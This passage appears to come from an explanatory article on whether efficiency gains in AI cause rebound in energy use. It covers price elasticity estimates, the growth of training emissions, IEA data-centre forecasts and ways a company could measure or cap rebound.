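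Suppose an AI service uses 100 megawatt-hours a month. Its energy per request then falls tenfold while the number of requests grows 25-fold, so its monthly use rises to 250 megawatt-hours. If the efficiency gain caused all the growth in requests, rebound was 267%. But the service might have attracted 20 times as many requests anyway because the model had become more capable.

| Megawatt-hours a month | Efficiency caused all the growth | Requests would have grown 20-fold anyway |
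|---|---|---|
| Use without the efficiency gain | 100 | 2,000 |
| Use with the gain, if it attracted no extra requests | 10 | 200 |
| Actual use | 250 | 250 |
| Expected saving | 90 | 1,800 |
| Actual saving | −150 | 1,750 |
| Rebound | 267% | 3% |

Growth in electricity use is rebound only if efficiency gains caused it. Meter readings are the same whatever the cause, so nobody can calculate rebound from consumption figures alone. The calculation also requires an estimate of what people would have done without the efficiency gain.

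### Do lower prices lead to much more use?

Efficiency raises use mainly by lowering prices. Price elasticity measures how strongly buyers respond to a price change. At an elasticity of 1, a 1% price cut brings about 1% more use. If price and energy per request both fall tenfold, an elasticity of 0.5 means 3.2 times as many requests and 68% less energy in total. At an elasticity of 1.2, requests grow nearly 16-fold and total energy rises by 58%. The 25-fold growth in the example would need an elasticity of about 1.4.

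Prices rarely fall as fast as energy use, because AI providers also have to pay for chips. If electricity is a tenth of the cost of an answer, halving electricity use lowers the price by 5% at most. If each 1% price cut raises use by 1%, use would grow by about 5%, and nearly all the energy saving would remain. Better cooling should therefore cause little rebound. A smaller model also needs less chip time, so its price can fall much further. Many people use chatbots for free, and for them rebound depends on whether providers raise usage limits when costs fall.

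The best estimate for AI comes from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They used data from OpenRouter, where several companies often sell the same open model at different prices. When they compared sales of the same model on the same day, a 1% lower price was associated with about 1.1% more tokens, with a margin of error of roughly 0.7% to 1.5%. Many of those buyers had presumably switched from a more expensive seller, which adds no computation. Demand in the market as a whole must respond less to price, so Demirer and colleagues read the result as evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run.

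The data leave the long-run effect unclear, since companies take time to decide what to use AI for. They also suggest a form of rebound that elasticity does not measure. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price customers paid per token barely changed. Customers seem to have moved to better models instead of paying less per token.

Elasticity estimates vary for cloud computing, the older market closest to AI. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud service in 2013 and about 0.5 in a more recent study. It found no estimate for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in AI models. The higher figure comes from a young market that was still gaining customers, and AI may be at a similar stage now.

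### Training from 2013 to 2023

Developers can also use an efficiency gain to build something bigger, which researchers call producer rebound. Morand, Ligozat and Névéol (2024), in *How Green Can AI Be?*, looked for signs of it in the training of AI models. Of the 825 notable systems in a database kept by Epoch AI, 205 had enough information to study. For 112 of these, they calculated total graphics card time by multiplying the reported training time by the number of cards. For the other 93, they divided the number of arithmetic operations by 27% of the card's top speed, the share they assumed cards reach in practice. They then added a share of the emissions and metal use from making the servers. They also traced the manufacturing impact of 167 Nvidia cards released between 2013 and 2023.

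The cards used less and less energy per operation, but the electricity and emissions for training a model still grew exponentially. Developers used many more cards, and each card drew slightly more power and had a larger manufacturing footprint. Training emissions kept rising even when Morand and colleagues simulated electricity that got 25% cleaner every year from 2019.

These results are consistent with rebound, but they don't show that efficiency caused the growth. Developers may have trained larger models because larger models worked better and investors were willing to pay. The study includes neither prices nor a comparison group of developers who lacked efficient chips. A fixed budget also limits how much growth efficiency alone can explain. If the cost and energy of each operation both halve, a laboratory with the same budget can do twice the computation with the same electricity,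 which is a rebound of 100%. The laboratory would need a bigger budget to use more electricity than before.

*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, a follow-up by the same researchers covering 234 models up to 2025, found that models trained on more efficient cards used more energy. Card efficiency and training energy both rose over time, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. The paper also finds that computation per parameter stayed level or rose, and treats this as a sign that software gains went into growth. Computation per parameter doesn't account for how much better the newer models perform.

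The study also does not measure AI's total consumption. It estimates that training GPT-4 took about 33 gigawatt-hours, less than 0.01% of what the world's data centres used in 2025. Including failed runs and experiments would multiply the training figure, but AI's total consumption depends far more on how many models developers train and how many people use them.

### Electricity, emissions and forecasts

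The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the most widely used estimates of data-centre electricity.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use of data centres | 415 TWh | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |
| Share of world electricity | 1.5% | 1.5% | About 3% |
| Electricity use of AI-focused data centres | Not given | 50% more than in 2024 | Three times as much as in 2025 |

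The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the source of most of these figures, doesn't give AI's share of data centre electricity use, but its growth rates imply an upper limit. If consumption by AI-focused centres grew by half in 2025, the increase made up a third of what they used that year. Consumption by all data centres rose by 70 TWh, so unless other centres used less than the year before, AI-focused centres used at most about 210 TWh, or 43% of the total. This is not quite AI's share, because ordinary data centres also run AI.

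The IEA also reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If that held for all work in AI-focused data centres, a 50% rise in their electricity use would mean 15 times as much work. The number of users tripled over the same period, so the work per user would have grown about fivefold. Heavier tasks are a likely reason, since video, reasoning and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text answer. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) bases its forecast of further growth on these newer kinds of use.

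Such forecasts can be too high. Luccioni and colleagues recall that predictions of runaway electricity use by computers during the dot-com boom failed, partly because forecasters underestimated efficiency gains. In 2024 the IEA warned that electricity use by data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies could double by 2026. That warning now looks too high, though it described a possibility and included cryptocurrency mining. Data-centre use had been growing by 12% a year and grew by 17% in 2025, and even at the faster rate it would take more than four years to double.

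The IEA's next forecast has been more accurate so far. *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (The Star, 2025) reported that in April 2025 the IEA expected data centres to use about 945 TWh by 2030. A year later, the IEA had barely changed that figure. Growth in 2025 matched its projection, but one correct year is a weak test of a five-year forecast. Reaching 950 TWh requires growth of about 14% a year, slightly slower than in 2025. The IEA thinks equipment shortages make a much faster rise unlikely before 2030, but that growth could exceed its forecast afterwards.

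Companies also report rising emissions. Google's 2024 report showed emissions 48% above 2019 levels, and Microsoft's showed emissions 29% above 2020 levels. Google's total reached a record in 2025. These figures cover whole companies, not only AI. Luccioni and colleagues cite an analysis that estimated the true emissions of large technology companies' data centres at over 600% above the reported values.

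The IEA expects emissions from the world's data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, about 2% of all emissions from electricity.

### Would demand have grown anyway?

Skeptics of the rebound argument say AI use is growing because AI has become more useful. Evidence on prices and investment plans partly supports them. Five technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend 75% more in 2026, which is hard to explain by cheaper answers alone.

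But companies also name efficiency as a cause of rising consumption. Schön and colleagues cite a 2022 account in which Meta said its electricity demand for AI kept rising because efficiency gains had encouraged "additional novel AI use cases". This is closer to causal evidence than a trend line because Meta could see its own decisions, but the quoted passage doesn't say how much of the growth efficiency explains. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* that its lower prices make high-volume work economical "at much greater scale". This describes the direct rebound mechanism, but OpenAI has a commercial incentive to predict that a price cut will attract customers.

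The two explanations are also hard to separate, because many capable models, such as reasoning models, would be too expensive to offer without efficient chips. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that efficiency used to save energy because the demand for computation was finite, and that reasoning may have no such natural limit. A payroll program is finished once everyone is paid, but a reasoning model can often use more computation to improve an answer, so making each operation more efficient may just lead to longer chains of reasoning.

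### Efficiency can make the same growth less costly

Even if efficiency doesn't lower total consumption, it may keep the total lower than it would otherwise have been. Evidence from older data centres supports this. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* reports that their workload rose by 340% while their energy use rose by 20% to 70%, so energy per unit of work fell by 61% to 73%. Without that gain, the same work would have taken 4.4 times the original energy. Some of the work would not have been done without the gain, so the true saving was smaller than this comparison implies.

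Part of that gain came from moving work out of small server rooms into large, efficient data centres, which operators can do only once. For much of the 2010s, researchers observed rapid growth in computation with nearly flat electricity use, but that pattern has since ended.

The IEA reports bottlenecks in grid connections, chips and memory, and expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. When customers are waiting for capacity, a provider that frees a chip by making one job more efficient can give it to the next customer, so the site does more work with the same amount of electricity. Rebound is then close to 100%, even if no price has changed, but it can't go much higher until someone builds more capacity. Efficiency gains are therefore unlikely to lower electricity use at full sites in the next year or two, though they may reduce how many sites companies need later.

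Rebound can also benefit people. Someone who asks more questions because answers are cheaper presumably gets something out of them, so a rebound of 100% can leave people better off without doing more harm to the climate.

### Savings that AI enables elsewhere

The IEA estimates that established uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is roughly 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. Achieving these savings depends on removing barriers such as the lack of digital skills, which energy companies named as the biggest obstacle.

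AI may also raise energy use by making the economy grow faster. The same IEA analysis puts this effect at 1% to 4% of global energy demand in 2035. The growth and savings estimates have slightly different bases, but they are close enough to suggest that extra growth could cancel the potential savings. If the full savings were achieved, the net effect would range from a reduction of about 2% to an increase of about 1%, so these figures are not enough to determine whether AI would lower energy use overall.

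A Google study found that the company's navigation software reduced emissions by an average of 3.4%, but drivers who reach their destination more easily may drive more, which would reduce the saving. Some uses of AI are meant to increase production, and an account of AI's savings that leaves them out will be too favourable. Luccioni and colleagues cite an estimate by Microsoft employees that a single deal with ExxonMobil, to raise oil and gas output by 50,000 barrels a day, could cause emissions several times larger than Microsoft's carbon removal target for that year. Kunkel and colleagues cite a study that found that the digital sector invested four times as much in oil and gas as in renewable and nuclear energy in 2022.

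### One system at a time

Under sustainability by design, each team is meant to reduce the footprint of its own system, but how much of the reduction lasts depends on the kind of demand the system meets. The company that sorts customers' messages receives 10 million a month whichever model it uses, so its direct rebound should be near zero unless it starts sorting other mail. A video generator has no fixed amount of work, so halving the energy per clip could easily lead users to make twice as many clips, or longer ones. A team should therefore find out what limits the use of its product before counting on a saving.

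A company could also measure direct rebound by offering a random half of its customers the more efficient version, with the lower price or higher usage limit it allows, and comparing the two groups' total electricity use over several months. This would miss the effects of new customers and of savings spent elsewhere, but the company wouldn't have to guess how much electricity its existing customers would have used without the change. If electricity use rises sharply, the company can set a monthly energy budget for the whole product in addition to a limit per request.

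Making efficiency compulsory would not solve the problem. Tech Policy Press' *Jevons Paradox Makes Regulating AI Sustainability Imperative* argues that rebound makes voluntary commitments inadequate. But a legal duty to pick the more efficient model also makes each answer cheaper, and users can still respond by asking for more. Refusing to build a system has a similar weakness during a chip shortage, because the provider can rent the unused chips to someone else. A team can control how much its own product consumes, but only a limit on a whole site or sector, such as the caps that Hacker and others have proposed, would control what happens to the capacity it frees.
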